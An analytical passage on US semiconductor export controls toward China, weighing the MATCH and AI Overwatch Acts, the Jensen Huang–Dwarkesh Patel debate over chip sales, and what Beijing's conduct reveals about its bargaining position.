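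Existing rules have already caused friction with South Korea. SK Hynix hoped to pay for part of a possible $45 billion investment in New York by expanding production in Dalian with American tools. The Commerce Department was reluctant to allow the tool transfers, as Lee (2026) recounts in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times then urged Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. If Seoul enforced the HBM controls half-heartedly, Washington would lose some of its best leverage even without any progress by CXMT.

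#### Writing controls into law

A president can trade away an export control only if he has the power to lift it. The MATCH Act would put controls on chipmaking tools into law and leave the Commerce Department less discretion, although it includes a national security waiver, according to Lokmat Times' *Bipartisan MATCH Act aims to tighten chip export controls*.

A companion measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would go further on finished chips by banning sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and giving Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Trump could not offer Blackwells to Xi during the ban, so the US would still deny China the chips but lose most of the leverage they provide. Many of the bill's supporters want this. Senator Elizabeth Warren said before the summit that Congress should set AI export policy through legislation rather than leave it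 to talks between the administration and China.

Negotiators changed the MATCH Act's servicing provision in a way that preserves more leverage. According to Faisal, an earlier version banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted tools in China, while the new one would require them to get American permission. An administration could grant or refuse that permission depending on how Beijing behaved.

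Legal limits can make a negotiator's refusal more believable, and so can public opinion. In a survey for the Ronald Reagan Institute, 57 per cent of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 per cent opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). But Beijing will not concede much in return for a promise of relief that Congress could block within a month.

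### Whether the controls backfire

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can cut off its rivals, as happened when Iranian banks lost access to the SWIFT payment-messaging system. They call this the chokepoint effect, and they expected targets to respond by leaving the network, using the same tactic against the stronger state, or reshaping the network to be less vulnerable. China's drive for domestic chips and its controls on rare earths closely fit this prediction.

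Using a chokepoint therefore gives others, possibly including countries that Washington has not targeted, a reason to escape it. An industry group whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google made a similar argument to Congress in September. It opposed a bill that would require location tracking on advanced chips, arguing that "merely creating the impression" of deeper American government control over the technology would do harm.

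How fast a country can escape American leverage depends on what it has to replace. A Chinese company can switch some of its inference to Huawei's Ascend chips within months, but building a reliable EUV machine takes many years, however much Beijing wants one.

#### The case for selling

Huang made the fullest case for selling chips to China in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Jensen Huang*). He argued that computing platforms are hard to leave because developers build up years of software and skills around them, and said that half of the world's AI developers were in China. If they keep writing for Nvidia's chips, he argued, Chinese models will run best on American hardware wherever people use them. If they move to Huawei's chips, those could become the standard in countries that adopt China's open models.

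Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, agrees that controls push Chinese companies towards local suppliers. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, he adds that Washington has to keep extending its controls to more of the digital economy to make them work. For example, the November rule moved from chip shipments to the customers of data centres in Malaysia. Mueller compares the controls to the failed American attempt to restrict encryption in the 1990s, but people can't copy a lithography machine the way they can copy encryption software.

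The best evidence for this side is that Nvidia, by Huang's account, held 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls. Chinese industrial policy since 2014 had not led companies to buy Chinese AI chips. They had a much stronger reason to do so once Washington cut them off from American chips.

Unpredictable rules made this worse. Just Security argues that reversals like those over Nvidia's H20 drive customers to Huawei, whose deliveries Washington cannot interrupt with a new deal. On this view, a moderate rule that lasted might promote Chinese chips less than rules that alternate between strict and lenient.

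#### The case for controls

Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing was going to replace American chips anyway. Just Security cites an estimate by Chris Miller of Tufts University that China has spent roughly as much as the entire US CHIPS Act, about $53 billion, almost every year since 2014. Selling chips to China can keep it dependent on them only if Beijing allows the sales, and in 2026 it held back most of the H200s.

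Patel doubted that selling chips would create lasting dependence. China bought Teslas and iPhones in large numbers and still built carmakers and phone companies that now dominate its market. American AI laboratories also use several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's. Huang answered that moving a model takes a lot of work. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Ascend chips supports him, but the company has since begun publishing tools for them, so switching is getting easier.

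Patel's main argument for denying China compute was that any additional amount helps it train better models and run more copies of them, including models that can find and exploit software flaws. He argued that American companies developed this capability first, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and could hold the model back while others repaired their software, so a delay of a year or two may be valuable even if China catches up later. Patel was playing devil's advocate in making these arguments, according to the commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*.

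Huang thought that Washington should deal with the danger by talking to Beijing and to Chinese researchers, and that the United States was far enough ahead to sell some chips safely. But he exaggerated the American lead when he said that the United States had 100 times as much compute as anywhere else. That can't be right if China has access to about an eighth of the world's total, as ChinaTalk estimates. He also said that China had plenty of logic chips and older high-bandwidth memory, but the shortage of memory and the rising price of Ascends suggest that it doesn't.

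Patel noticed a tension in Huang's position. If Nvidia's chips are so much better that Chinese companies would choose them, denying those chips must hurt China in some way. If Huawei could replace them completely, Nvidia would have little chance of winning the market back. Huang replied that companies without a better choice take what is available. That explains why Huawei's sales grew, but in saying it Huang also conceded that the controls leave Chinese companies with worse chips.

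#### How the evidence weighs

The two sides are partly talking about different products. Selling China finished chips can take customers from Huawei, while selling it tools and memory helps Huawei's suppliers make more chips. Controls on finished chips could therefore speed up Chinese substitution even as controls on tools slow it. For that reason, Just Security favours strict controls on tools and looser ones on all but the most sensitive chips. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, would sell China neither powerful chips nor chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Both Amodei and Huang have money at stake because Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and Nvidia wants to sell to them.

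A chip sold to China replaces a Huawei chip only if Huawei has chips to spare. In 2026 it had none, so selling China another H200 would mostly have added to the country's compute. Huang's argument becomes stronger if Huawei can supply the whole market later in the decade, because American sales would then take customers and income from Huawei. Software matters sooner, because a developer who switches to Huawei's Ascend chips in 2026 may stay with them even when Nvidia's chips become available again.

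The controls probably sped up the switch to Chinese AI chips by giving Huawei customers it had failed to win by itself. They also kept Chinese developers short of compute. It is much less clear that lifting the controls now would make China dependent on American chips again, because Beijing has shown that it will limit sales even when Washington allows them.

Huang has become more cautious in public. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), his written testimony to the Senate on 3 December, he still said that the world's AI infrastructure should use American technology, but he did not ask for more sales to China. The scandal around him had made it harder to argue for those sales. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026) observed that people had previously attributed his advocacy to ordinary self-interest. However,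 his conduct has no bearing on how quickly Chinese companies would abandon Nvidia's software.

### Confidence as a bargaining position

Beijing would have a reason to look confident even if it were not. Suppose Chinese output in the earlier example is 100 units but Washington believes it is 300. American negotiators will then expect no more than $4.2 billion for relief worth $10 billion to Beijing. Asking for chips at a summit would reveal how much China needs them.

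Beijing's silence on export controls is weak evidence of confidence, because a bluffing government could keep quiet just as easily as a confident one. Its refusal of H200s is stronger evidence, because it deprives Chinese companies of a great deal of compute. Beijing might still accept that loss if it hoped to win relief on memory or tools for fewer concessions, but the wish to protect Huawei explains the refusals more simply. Huawei's announcement of a faster chip a week before Xi's visit was probably routine rather than staged for the summit, since the company had also published a roadmap the previous September.

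Beijing's public opposition to the MATCH Act is hard to reconcile with a pure bluff, because a government trying to look unconcerned would have done better to say less. When senators moved in July to put the chip measures into the defence bill, Chinese officials denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Still, the officials chose their words carefully. In a statement quoted by Roll Call, they warned of damage to "the international economic and trade order" but did not mention that Chinese factories need foreign machines and repairs.

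Beijing may therefore have been fairly relaxed about the chips that Huawei could soon match while trying to hide how much it needed tools and memory. An American offer on HBM or tool servicing would help test this. If Beijing was hiding its need, it should be willing to give up a lot in return, probably in private. Washington has not publicly made such an offer.
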